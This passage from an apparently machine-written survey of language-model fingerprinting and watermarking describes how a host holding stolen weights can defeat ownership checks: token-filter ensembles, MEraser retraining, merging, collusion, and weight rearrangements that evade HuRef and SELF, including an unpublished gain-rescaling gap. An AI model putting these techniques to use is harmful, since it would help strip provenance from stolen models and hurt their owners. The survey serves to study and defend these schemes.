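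Hwang and colleagues instead give the bonus only to green tokens whose scores are already close to the top score. In a sentence where "nice" and "fine" are almost equally likely, the bonus may determine which one the model picks, but "purple" gets no bonus. The owner uses the original model to find these near-ties in the suspect's answers and counts only the tokens at those points. In two of their settings, the watermark raised perplexity by 2% and 4%, compared with 11% and 25% when they gave the bonus to randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability.

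This signal is too sparse to detect reliably in one short answer, but it accumulates over hundreds of answers. Hwang and colleagues tested it against changes in prompts and sampling, quantization, pruning (setting the less important weights to zero) and fine-tuning. They did not test whether a host could steal the green lists. A near-tie watermark changes fewer probabilities, which should make the lists harder to learn. But the host can generate unlimited text from its own copy, while the owner has to pay for every answer. More text won't remove all the host's errors, because some differences between the two models are unrelated to the watermark.

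### Overused words in Perinucleus answers

A host can use a simpler version of the same comparison to look for memorised fingerprints. Perinucleus fingerprints pair each question with its own unusual answer, but when there are thousands of questions, some answers begin with the same token. Training on these answers can make the model use that token too often in ordinary text.

Nasery and colleagues planted 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints in a model, had it generate many texts and counted how often each word occurred. They divided these frequencies by those from a model without fingerprints, since a planted answer may be a common English word. Some of the planted answers had exceptionally high ratios. A host could suppress these words in every reply.

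They measured the frequencies but not how many fingerprints such a list would hide or how much it would harm customers. Only some planted answers were conspicuous, and suppressing a common word would damage many replies. The attack would probably work less well against 16 fingerprints than against 4,096, so an owner who plants more fingerprints to survive other attacks may make this one easier.

### Recognising how a model ends its answers

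In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a fingerprint that does not depend on particular words. Their method, PROSE, teaches the model to end its answers in one domain with a sentence that has one of four secret structures. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" share a structure because both link a calculation to its numerical result. PROSE represents each structure as an abstract meaning representation, a graph of who or what does what in a sentence. The graph omits names, numbers and word choices.

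To plant the fingerprint, the owner has another language model write answers that end with the chosen structures, keeps those that match well enough, and trains on 500 of them mixed with 500 ordinary examples. The check uses 100 new questions from the domain and requires at least 22 of the conclusions to match.

Sun and colleagues derived this threshold from three unmarked models, none of which produced a match in 100 answers. At 95% confidence, zero matches in 100 are compatible with a true match rate of up to 2.95%. At that rate, the chance of 22 accidental matches is below one in 1,000, according to a conservative bound. If the answers were independent, the exact binomial calculation would allow a threshold of only ten.

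But matches from one model may not be independent, because a model can use the same kind of conclusion repeatedly. An unrelated model with a habit that happens to produce matches could easily exceed 22 matches, however many questions the owner asked. Three control models are too few to show how common such habits are.

PROSE identified its models in all 57 tests, which covered 19 conditions on each of three models. The conditions included different prompts and sampling settings, quantization, pruning, rewording the questions, and translating the answers into French and back. On one model, the fingerprint also survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets. In a version for medical questions, 94–96% of the unaltered models' conclusions matched.

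The domain watermark did worse in the same experiments, failing in seven of the 19 conditions on Llama-3.2-3B and after three of the four fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-3B. Sun and colleagues planted it in mathematics, where the model often has little choice of words, and trained only a small set of added weights. These choices may explain why Gloaguen and colleagues got much better results with French.

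The PROSE fingerprint can transfer to a model that never contained the original weights. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 answers from the fingerprinted one, only 50 of them about mathematics, and 57 of the new model's 100 test conclusions matched. This transfer helps an owner detect copying done through an API. However, a match doesn't prove that the host has the weights, and a developer who unknowingly trained on such answers could be falsely accused.

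Sun and colleagues leave two threats to future work: leaked templates and removal attacks designed for PROSE. Such a removal attack could be simple because the check uses only the final sentence. A host that knows the method could use a small model to extract the number and replace that sentence with something like "Answer: 42", and customers would lose almost nothing.

A host could look for the templates by asking its copy thousands of questions and comparing the endings of the answers with those from other models. Between 96% and 100% of the unaltered models' mathematics answers matched one of four structures, so the pattern should be easy to spot once the host looks at mathematics.

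### Scoring an answer with the owner's model

TOPF, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses statistical tendencies the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to alter it. The owner sends the suspect model about 20 ordinary questions and scores the tokens of each answer with their own model and three public reference models. As in EverTracer, the reference scores correct for text that would be likely under any model.

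A small neural network converts each set of probabilities into a list of numbers. Yang and colleagues trained it to give similar lists to answers from the same model and different lists to answers from different models. Each known model has a centre, the average of its lists. If z̄ is the suspect's average, c_s the centre of the owner's model and c_m the centre of model m, the score is

score = p_s · sim(z̄, c_s), where p_s = exp(κ · sim(z̄, c_s)) / Σ_m exp(κ · sim(z̄, c_m)).

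Here sim measures similarity, κ controls how sharply the score separates the models, and the sum covers the owner's model and the references. The score is high only when the suspect is close to the owner's model and closer to it than to the references.

The table gives the results for six protected models. The middle column shows how many derived models the check caught when the threshold allowed 3% of independent models to fail. The last column shows accuracy with a threshold chosen on separate validation models.

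| Protected model | Derived models caught | Accuracy with preset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 90% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores perfectly separated derived models from independent ones, but the preset threshold misjudged about one case in nine. An owner therefore needs a good threshold as well as a good score. A 3% false alarm rate is also too high for accusations based on this test alone, since screening 1,000 unrelated services would produce about 30 false alarms.

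Asking 20 questions instead of 3 raised the share of Qwen3-8B's derived models that the check caught from 69% to 89%, because averaging reduces the randomness of individual answers. But averaging can't remove a real resemblance between two independently trained models. The green-list test doesn't have this limitation, because the owner chooses the key at random and an unrelated model should not systematically favour its green tokens.

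Of the common changes that Yang and colleagues tested, fine-tuning and merging lowered the similarity most. Deliberate evasion remains untested. Changing the first few tokens would probably have little effect, because the score uses the whole answer. A host could instead reword the whole answer with another model, though this would lower its quality somewhat. The host could also hide the model's reasoning and show only a short conclusion, leaving the owner far fewer tokens to score.

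## Combining several models

A host with several models of similar quality can compare their answers instead of having to work out which behaviors an owner planted in a single model. The models usually agree on a customer's question, but a secret query draws the planted answer from only one of them. The host can return whatever answer the others support without knowing anything about the fingerprint.

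### Voting among image classifiers

Hitaj and Mancini tested this idea on image classifiers in 2018, alongside their detector for abstract triggers. Software passes each image to every stolen classifier and returns the class with the most votes. If all the classifiers disagree, it picks one of their answers at random. The test used seven classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each classifier had its own ten abstract triggers with random labels, and returned the assigned label for all ten when queried alone. When the classifiers voted together, owners could verify at most 25.5% of their triggers on average. With only three classifiers, the figure was 34%.

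A simple model of the vote predicts a higher figure for three classifiers. Suppose the owner's classifier always gives the planted label, while the other two, which have never seen such an image, each pick one of the ten classes at random:

- At least one of them picks the planted label with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the label wins.
- They agree on some other class with probability 9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and the label loses.
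- All three classifiers disagree with probability 0.72, and the random choice picks the label a third of the time, which adds 0.24.

The owner should therefore see 19% + 24% = 43% of the labels. The same reasoning gives about 32% for seven classifiers, if ties are also broken at random.

Chance could explain the gap. Three classifiers have only 30 triggers between them, so 34% is about ten matches instead of the predicted thirteen, and a shortfall that large would occur about one time in five. The classifiers' guesses may also not be independent. They had similar architectures and learned the same digits, so they may all classify a given abstract shape as an 8. If the other two agreed 35% of the time instead of 10%, they would outvote the owner's classifier more often and the prediction would fall to 34%.

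Hitaj and Mancini conclude that an owner could not claim the model with confidence. This is true with ten triggers, because an unrelated ten-class model would match three or more of them 7% of the time. But with 100 triggers and the same 34% match rate, the owner would see 34 matches, which an unrelated model would produce less than once in ten billion checks. More classes also help the owner. For seven classifiers with a thousand classes, Hitaj and Mancini put the match rate near 1/7, because the other classifiers almost never agree by accident, so the software chooses at random. The owner would then see about 14 matches in 100 triggers, while an unrelated model would average 0.1.

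### Dropping words that only one model suggests

A language model offers the host more to compare, because it ranks many possible tokens at every step. The token filter attack of Fu and colleagues uses these rankings as follows:

1. Each model lists its 20 most probable next tokens.
2. The software takes every pair of models and keeps the tokens that both list. If a pair has nothing in common, it keeps both lists in full.
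3. It pools the tokens kept from all the pairs and averages each one's probability across the models, counting zero where a model did not list it.
4. It outputs the token with the highest average, and all the models continue from there.

One of the Chain & Hash fingerprints in the experiments pairs the question "What is your favorite cloud shape?" with the response "The answer is Iris". The table uses invented probabilities to show how the filter would treat the last word of that response.

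| Token | Fingerprinted model | Second model | Third model | Average | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 97% | – | – | 32.3% | No |
| cumulus | 1% | 50% | 40% | 30.3% | Yes |
| a | 1% | 30% | – | 10.3% | Yes |
| the | – | – | 30% | 10.0% | No |

Averaging alone would still output "Iris", because the fingerprinted model assigns it such a high probability. The filter removes it because it isn't on any other model's list. Longer lists are more likely to include the planted token by accident. When the lists grew from 20 tokens to 30, the attack's success against ImF on one Qwen model fell from 100% to 90%.

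### Letting the models judge each other's answers

The sentence verification attack works on finished answers. Each model writes an answer, calculates the perplexity of the other models' answers, and votes for the one with the lowest perplexity. The software returns the answer with the most votes. If every answer gets one vote, it returns the answer from the model the host designated as primary.

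With three models, the planted answer wins if both of the other models prefer it. It also wins if only one prefers it and the remaining votes split evenly, provided it came from the primary model. The attack therefore depends on planted answers looking odd to the other models. A hashed answer such as "Iris" looks odd, but an ImF answer fits its question, so the other models may prefer it.

Fu and colleagues tried both attacks with six primary models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with ten fingerprints. They paired each primary model with two helper models, a Llama and a Qwen, which carried fingerprints from other schemes.

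| Scheme in the primary model | Token filter, average success | Sentence verification, average success | Sentence verification, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% | 90–100% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | 100% | 78% | 50–100% |

The 78% average would not protect the host, because in three of the six ImF ensembles the owner still received at least three complete planted sentences in ten queries, which would be hard to explain as coincidence. The token filter did much better, though in a small test. It allowed no matches in 60 queries per scheme, which is compatible with a true match rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, an owner with 128 fingerprints might still see six matches. When the owners of all three models checked, the filter let through only one planted answer in one of the 18 ensembles.

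Fu and colleagues counted only exact matches. This favours the attack on ImF, because changing one word of a sentence is enough to prevent a match. A looser rule would help the owner only a little, since unrelated models also write similar answers to ImF's prompts.

Sentence verification also became less effective when all three models carried fingerprints from the same scheme with different secrets, probably because the models had learned similar responses. For example, one model trained with Instructional Fingerprinting begins its planted answer with "Based on my fingerprint, the message is", and another with "according to the fingerprint, the message is". Neither would assign the other's answer a very low probability. The token filter remained effective in this setting.

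### Comparison with other attacks

Fu and colleagues compared their attacks with others on two models. MEraser retrains a model on mismatched questions and answers to break the fingerprint, then on clean data to restore its abilities. UniTE, a general method for combining models, pools their token lists and averages the probabilities, without the filter. The merging test averaged the fingerprinted model's weights with those of a clean counterpart. The table gives attack success against Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and ImF, in that order.

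| Attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| MEraser | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 100% |
| Merging in equal parts | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 100% |
| UniTE with three models | 100%, 20%, 50% | 0%, 10%, 90% |
| Sentence verification | 90%, 100%, 90% | 100%, 100%, 90% |
| Token filter | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

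Comparing UniTE with the token filter shows that the filtering accounts for most of the attack's success. MEraser did about as well as the two new attacks, but unlike the token filter it needs training, and its training settings had to suit each fingerprinting scheme. A host that doesn't know which scheme it faces can't easily choose those settings.

### Whether the host still needs the stolen model

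Averaged across six benchmarks, the token filter matched or beat the best single model in every ensemble. Sentence verification mostly scored close to the primary model and never beat a much stronger helper. These results are less impressive than they sound, because Fu and colleagues chose the two best models available as helpers. Some of the fingerprinted models also performed poorly on their own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 58% with a Chain & Hash fingerprint but only 25% with ImF, so an ensemble could easily improve on the ImF version.

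A host with two helper models that good could serve those and leave out the stolen model. Nasery and colleagues exclude this situation from their threat model. The host might still want to use all three if their strengths differ, or if it also needs to hide the helpers' fingerprints.

The filter is least suitable for the models most worth stealing, because when only one model can give the right answer, the other two may not list it, and the filter will discard it as it does "Iris". It would probably discard MiniCPM's readings of bamboo slips for this reason. The benchmarks would hardly show this loss, because five of the six have a short list of possible answers, which any competent model would include among its 20 tokens. Only the trivia questions require an answer that the other models might not list.

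Running an ensemble of three models of similar size also takes about three times the memory and computing of running one, and the token filter has to wait for the slowest model at every step. Sentence verification adds six rounds of scoring, since each model scores two answers, and customers see nothing until all three answers are complete. A host could reserve the ensemble for queries that a filter requiring little computing flags as suspicious, but the host would depend on that filter to catch the owner's tests.

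### Merging the weights into one model

Merging avoids the running costs by combining the models before anyone uses them. It normally requires models that developers fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights then still correspond. If θ_b stands for the base model's weights and θ_i for those of fine-tuned model i, a weighted merge is

θ_merged = θ_b + Σ α_i (θ_i − θ_b), with Σ α_i = 1.

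Each share α_i scales down everything that fine-tuning changed in that model, including the fingerprint. If planting the fingerprint moved one weight by 0.02, a 10% share leaves a shift of 0.002. Once the share is small enough, the planted answer is no longer the most probable one, but the merge also dilutes the skills the host took the model for.

MergePrint prepares for this dilution, as Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEPRINT*, describe. The owner doesn't know which models a host will add, so the method imitates a merge with the base model alone:

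θ_pseudo = θ_b + α (θ_owner − θ_b).

The owner picks a word, such as "transformer", sets α to 0.3, and uses GCG to search for a query that makes this diluted model, but not the base model, produce the word. The owner then sets α to 0.1 and adjusts the full model's weights until the diluted version produces the word reliably. The fingerprint therefore still works when diluted to a tenth of its strength in the full model. The whole process takes less than ten minutes.

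Yamabe and colleagues used MergePrint to plant a fingerprint in WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model based on Llama 2, and merged it with Llama 2's chat model. The fingerprint remained detectable across a range of merging methods when WizardMath made up 10% of the merged model. Fingerprints from Instructional Fingerprinting, and from a scheme that searches for queries without changing the weights, had nearly disappeared at a 50% share. MergePrint's fingerprint weakens below the share for which the owner trained it. When the owner trained for a 30% share (α = 0.3), only 20% of replies contained the planted word at a 10% share.

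These results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that every Instructional Fingerprint in Mistral-7B survived when the fingerprinted model made up 40%, 50% or 60% of the merge. The difference may come from the choice of partner, since Fu and colleagues merged each model with a clean version of itself, while the chat model brought changes of its own that could interfere with the fingerprint. Their Qwen results are harder to explain. Equal merges removed all the Instructional Fingerprints, but 40:60 and 60:40 merges removed none, even though one of these ratios includes less of the fingerprinted model than an equal merge.

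Interference also limits MergePrint. The fingerprint survived in equal merges of up to six models, but it disappeared when a seventh, trained further on Japanese, was added with a merging method called TIES. When models would move a weight in opposite directions, TIES discards the changes in one direction instead of averaging them all, so some of the fingerprint's changes can be lost entirely.

An owner can plant several MergePrint fingerprints in case some fail. Of 20 in one model, 17 appeared in at least 96% of replies after an equal merge with the chat model, while the other three rarely or never appeared. Yamabe and colleagues leave to future work cases where a host trains a new model on the stolen model's answers or builds the stolen model into a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many component networks. A host can also defeat a MergePrint fingerprint without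 merging the model, by using a perplexity filter to catch the fingerprint queries.

### Hosts that compare differently marked copies

When an owner marks each licensee's copy differently to trace leaks, two licensees can defeat the tracing by collusion, combining their copies to remove whatever differs between them. One company can do this alone by obtaining several copies. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) describes how a participant in joint training could pose as several data owners to collect them.

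The copies come from the same model, so averaging their weights takes almost no computation and barely affects quality. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging fingerprinted image generators gave a model that still made good pictures but matched none of the colluders' fingerprints well. Their defence rearranges, rescales and flips the signs of some weights differently in each copy, without changing what the copy produces. For example, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 6 and then by 1, but the averaged weights are 4 and 2, which multiply to 8 instead of 6.

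With this defence, averaging two copies of Stable Diffusion v2 raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) from 23 to 79. The defence should have little effect on colluders who run their copies separately and compare the outputs.

Film distributors face a similar problem. In an example from *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), reviewers each receive a slightly different copy of a film, and some of them combine scenes from their copies into a pirated version. If the distributor uses a fingerprinting code to assign the differences, it can still identify at least one of the colluding reviewers. The code works only if the number of colluders stays within a fixed limit and they use only scenes they received.

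Nasery, Hayase and colleagues apply this idea to language models. The owner creates a pool of M fingerprints and puts each one into each copy with probability p. If all the copies carried the same fingerprints, colluders would find no differences, but the owner couldn't tell the copies apart. Colluders could detect and hide every fingerprint if no two copies shared one. With random assignment, K colluders all hold a given fingerprint with probability pᴷ. When they do, their copies give the same response to that fingerprint's query, so comparing responses doesn't reveal it.

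In an example with 2,048 copies, p is 0.243 and each copy holds about 500 fingerprints, which implies a pool of about 2,050. Suppose the colluders hide every planted answer on which their copies differ, and the owner suspects any copy that holds all the fingerprints that still appear. A single fingerprint clears an innocent copy if all the colluders hold it and the innocent copy doesn't, which happens with probability pᴷ(1 − p). The expected number of innocent suspects among N copies is therefore

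(N − K) · (1 − pᴷ(1 − p))ᴹ.

| Colluders | Fingerprints they all share, on average | Innocent copies under suspicion, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | Almost none |
| 3 | 29 | Almost none |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | About 550 |

This simple rule easily traces two or three colluders but is of little use against five. A larger p would leave the colluders with more fingerprints in common, but it would also make innocent copies more similar to guilty ones. That would help colluders who deliberately returned some of the answers that only one of them held. The owner also has to send the whole pool of queries, about 2,050 in this example.

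Nasery, Hayase and colleagues prove that a pool on the order of 2ᴷ · Kᴷ⁺¹ · log(N/δ) fingerprints is enough to identify at least one of up to K colluders with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, N, but much faster with the number of colluders. The part that depends on K rises from 32 for two colluders to 648 for three, 16,384 for four and 500,000 for five.

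Tracing therefore depends on how many fingerprints a model can hold. With earlier schemes, a model could hold a few hundred before it became noticeably worse. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues used Perinucleus answers to plant 24,576 in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on a general set of benchmarks. That is about fifty times what each copy needs in the 2,048-copy example, so the owner has spare queries when a check exposes some of them.

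The proof covers only colluders who rely on the differences between their copies. It doesn't cover a host that also suppresses suspiciously confident answers, as in the attacks on memorised fingerprints. Those attacks work on a single copy, so they can also hide the fingerprints that all the colluders share.

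## Changing the weights

Unlike filtering queries or editing replies, changing the weights can also protect a host against inspection. Some changes, such as fine-tuning, pruning and erasure, alter the model's behaviour and can defeat both an inspection and a check through the API. Others rearrange the numbers in the file without changing the model's answers. These don't help against an owner who only sends queries, but they can make a stolen file look unrelated to the original when an inspector compares the two.

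### Removing marks from image classifiers

Combining two attacks removed all eleven of the watermarks that Lukas and colleagues tested on ImageNet classifiers, though no single attack did. The first was transfer learning, in which the host takes a classifier that someone else trained for a different task and trains it to reproduce the stolen classifier's labels on a new set of images. The second was label smoothing, which mixes each of those labels with a little of every other class so that the new classifier learns them less confidently. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning alone removed all the watermarks tested.

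The host needs no correct labels for this, because the stolen classifier supplies them, but it needs many suitable images. A successful attack took about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. The best attack on the most resistant scheme lowered ImageNet accuracy by three percentage points, and the best attacks on the other schemes lowered it by at most two. A host that doesn't know which scheme it faces has to use the combined attack and may lose more accuracy.

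Lukas and colleagues also designed attacks that exploit how a particular scheme stores its mark. One scheme averages the filters in a layer (small grids of weights that respond to visual patterns) to get W̄, then reads the owner's message from the signs of weighted sums of W̄. If the host subtracts λW̄ from every filter, the new average is (1 − λ)W̄, and with λ above 1 the sign of every sum flips. The host then fine-tunes the classifier to recover its accuracy. Another scheme stores its message in the activity of particular neurons in a hidden layer. The host can remove this message by reordering the neurons, which takes almost no computing and changes none of the classifier's answers.

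### Erasing planted answers from a language model

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves planted answers in place. MEraser, the retraining method that Fu and colleagues compared with their own attacks, is more direct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, describe its two steps:

1. The host takes 300 question-and-answer pairs in several languages, shuffles the answers so that they no longer fit the questions, and trains the model on the result. This weakens the model's habit of giving particular answers to particular inputs, including the planted ones.
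2. The host trains the model on 600 correct pairs to restore its ordinary abilities.

The host doesn't need to know the secret queries or responses. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and pruning on Llama-2-7B. It covers Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and UTF, a scheme whose queries use tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Each cell gives the share of planted answers that survived, followed by the model's perplexity.

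| Treatment | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 4.8 | 100%, 9.3 | 100%, 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary examples | 100%, 4.5 | 75%, 4.3 | 0%, 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary examples | 100%, 3.9 | 3%, 3.9 | 0%, 4.1 |
| Pruning 20% of the model at random | 50%, 5.8 | 0%, 9.0 | 30%, 9.1 |
| Pruning the 20% estimated to matter least | 100%, 5.6 | 3%, 8.6 | 70%, 8.2 |
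| MEraser | 0%, 7.3 | 0%, 4.5 | 0%, 4.7 |

MEraser was the only one of these treatments that removed all the answers under all three schemes, and it did so on Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B too. But for some models and schemes, the host may not need a special method. Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary examples was enough to remove Chain & Hash from Llama-2-7B, although Fu and colleagues found that general fine-tuning removed none of the Chain & Hash answers from Mistral-7B.

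Zhang and colleagues conclude that MEraser does little harm, which is true for UTF and Chain & Hash but less so for Instructional Fingerprinting. With UTF and Chain & Hash, perplexity ended below its starting point, probably because planting the fingerprint had damaged the model and the later training repaired it. With Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity on Llama-2-7B rose from 4.8 to 17.3 in the first step and fell only to 7.3 in the second, 52% above its starting point. It ended 68% higher on Mistral-7B and 114% higher on AmberChat-7B. Scores on language-understanding tasks fell only slightly, but in those tasks the model mostly chooses between a few answers, so the scores may not reflect how well it writes.

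The sets of planted answers were also small. The Chain & Hash results come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests ten queries per model. Zero matches in 30 queries across three models can't rule out a survival rate of 10%. At that rate, an owner who planted 128 fingerprints would still get about 13 matches.

A host that steals many versions of the same model needs to do the first step only once. It trains a LoRA adapter for the original, unmarked model on the mismatched pairs, then adds the adapter to each fingerprinted copy. In most tests no planted answers survived, but in one, 37.5% of the UTF answers did. The host needs the unmarked original, which it can get if the owner published a base model and fingerprinted only the later versions. An owner can prevent this by fingerprinting the base model too.

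### Disguising the weights without changing an answer

A host that expects an inspection can disguise the weights without any training. The simplest disguise uses the layers that calculate attention. Let x_i and x_j be the hidden states of two tokens, written as rows of numbers. The layer multiplies the first by a query matrix W_Q and the second by a key matrix W_K, then takes the product of the results:

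score = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ / √d,

where d is the number of columns in each matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the score. The host can therefore pick any invertible matrix A, replace W_Q with W_Q A and replace W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The product stays the same:

(W_Q A)(W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

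For example, let W_Q be the single row (1, 2) and W_K the row (3, 1), whose product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the matrices become (1, 3) and (2, 1), but their product is still 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. An attention layer normally has several heads, each with its own query and key matrices, so the host can use a different A for each head. The same trick works on the value and output matrices, which determine what the layer passes on.

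The other part of each layer, the feed-forward network, computes σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where σ acts on each neuron separately. The host can reorder the neurons without changing the output by shuffling the columns of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the rows of W₂ in the same way. It can also shuffle the coordinates of the hidden state, as long as it uses the same order throughout the model.

Position encodings limit the choice of A. Many current models, including the Llama family, encode the distance t between two tokens by rotating the query and key vectors. The coordinates of each head form pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed as t grows. With this rotation written as R_t, the disguise changes the middle of the formula from W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ to W_Q A R_t A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. The two are equal for every distance only if A R_t = R_t A, so A can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. In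 a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves the host 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

Even this restricted choice can defeat a simple comparison. If the host rotates every pair by 90 degrees, (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The dot product of the old and new pairs is −ab + ba = 0, so the cosine similarity between the original and disguised query matrices is zero, as it would be for two unrelated matrices. The same is true of the key matrices. The host can choose A freely for the value and output matrices because there is no rotation between them.

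### Why comparing the weights directly fails

Cosine similarity is otherwise a good test of whether one model was derived from another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, joined all the weights of LLaMA-7B into one list and compared it with the lists from other models of the same size. The similarity was between 99.5% and 99.9% for ten models derived from LLaMA-7B, and below 1.6% for four independent models. Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the weights produced by the much longer original training, while separate training runs produce unrelated weights.

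They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty on this similarity to the original. As the similarity dropped, the model's benchmark scores fell quickly towards random guessing. They took this as evidence that a derived model has to stay close to the original to be useful.

The disguises above break that connection because they move the weights a long way without affecting performance. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the neurons, attention coordinates and hidden coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B, and its similarity to the original fell to 4%. A shuffled copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9%. Training away from the original harmed performance in the HuRef experiment only because it was a poor way to move the weights.

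### Quantities that survive the disguise

Zeng and colleagues' own solution was to compare products in which the host's changes cancel out. HuRef takes the embeddings of a few thousand rare tokens (the lists of numbers with which the model first represents them), arranges them as the rows of a matrix X and computes, for a given layer:

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ, M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ.

A disappears from M_a for the reason given above, and from M_b in the same way. The order of the feed-forward neurons cancels between W₁ and W₂, and any new order of the hidden coordinates cancels between X and the matrices next to it. Rare tokens are useful because later training changes their embeddings least. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the shuffled models that had scored 4% and 9% on direct comparison scored 100% on HuRef's products.

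*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) computes a fingerprint without the token embeddings, using the matrices W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_Qᵀ W_K. If P is a reordering of the hidden coordinates and A is an invertible matrix, the disguise turns the first into P W_Q W_Kᵀ Pᵀ, which has the same singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches space in different directions). It turns the second into Aᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)A⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it leaves unchanged). The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind in each of the first eight layers, and the verifier adds up the differences between two models' fingerprints.

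They tested this on OPT-1.3B, which adds position information at the input and so allows any invertible A within a head. When they disguised eight layers, the absolute changes to the query weights added up to 4.8 million. No output score changed by more than 0.0003, which is rounding error. The distance between the fingerprints was 0.026, far below 24, the threshold under which SELF treats two models as related.

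Heavy further training is a harder test because it changes the products. The table shows results for five models derived from Llama-2-7B. The two similarity columns come from Tang and colleagues' tests, and the distances come from the SELF paper.

| Derived model | Further training | Direct similarity | HuRef similarity | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million tokens | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.9 |
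| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion | 92.8% | 46.3% | 1.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 53.3% | 1.8% | 12.7 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 50.8% | 1.6% | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 2.2% | 28.9% | 16.8 |

HuRef's score for Code Llama is so low that the model could pass for an independent one. The SELF paper, using older figures, gives 25.5% for the same pair, which would still stand out from the 3% or less that Zeng and colleagues found for independent models. The scores probably differ because the teams implemented the method differently. Either way, evading the check like this would be expensive for a host. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so another 500 billion adds about a quarter of the original training.

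SELF recognised all five, but the pruned version of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, before any further training, came near the limit with a distance of 23.3. The nearest unrelated model was at 34.5. On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF classified 99.6% of the comparisons correctly, using a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy on that same benchmark. It missed a merged model that contained only a very small share of the owner's weights. Quantization hardly changed the distance; rounding each weight to four bits moved Llama-2-7B by only 0.016. Pruning a quarter of Llama-2-7B ruined its predictions on one standard text collection while the distance was still below 24.

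Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B specifically to increase the SELF distance. The distance stayed below 17 even when the model had become much worse. But the attack minimised 1 divided by the distance, which is an odd choice because the gradient of that objective shrinks with the square of the distance. It is a hundred times weaker at a distance of 10 than at 1, and weaker still near the threshold. A host could instead penalise the shortfall from 24, and might do less damage to the model.

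### A disguise that both methods leave open

The host may not need to train the model. Zeng and colleagues' equations leave out the normalisation step before each attention layer, although they describe their list of rearrangements as complete. In this step, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The host can double one gain and halve the matching row of W_Q, W_K and W_V. The two changes cancel exactly, so the model's answers stay the same.

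But W_Q W_Kᵀ does change. If D is the diagonal matrix of factors by which the host multiplied the gains, the product becomes D⁻¹ W_Q W_Kᵀ D⁻¹, which has different singular values. The factors don't cancel in HuRef's formula either, because X contains the embeddings before normalisation. SELF scales each list of values to a standard length, which would cancel a single factor applied to every coordinate, but the host can choose a different factor for each one.

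A verifier who knows about this disguise can undo it by multiplying the gains into the matrices before calculating anything. The product is then the same for the original and the disguised copy. The weakness is therefore in the formulas as published, and fixing it takes almost no extra work. But a score suggesting that two models are unrelated proves little unless the verifier has first undone every rearrangement that leaves the outputs unchanged.

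*AWM* (2026), a later method from HuRef's first author, handles reordering differently. It solves a linear assignment problem to find the best one-to-one matching between the parts of two models, then compares the aligned weights.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

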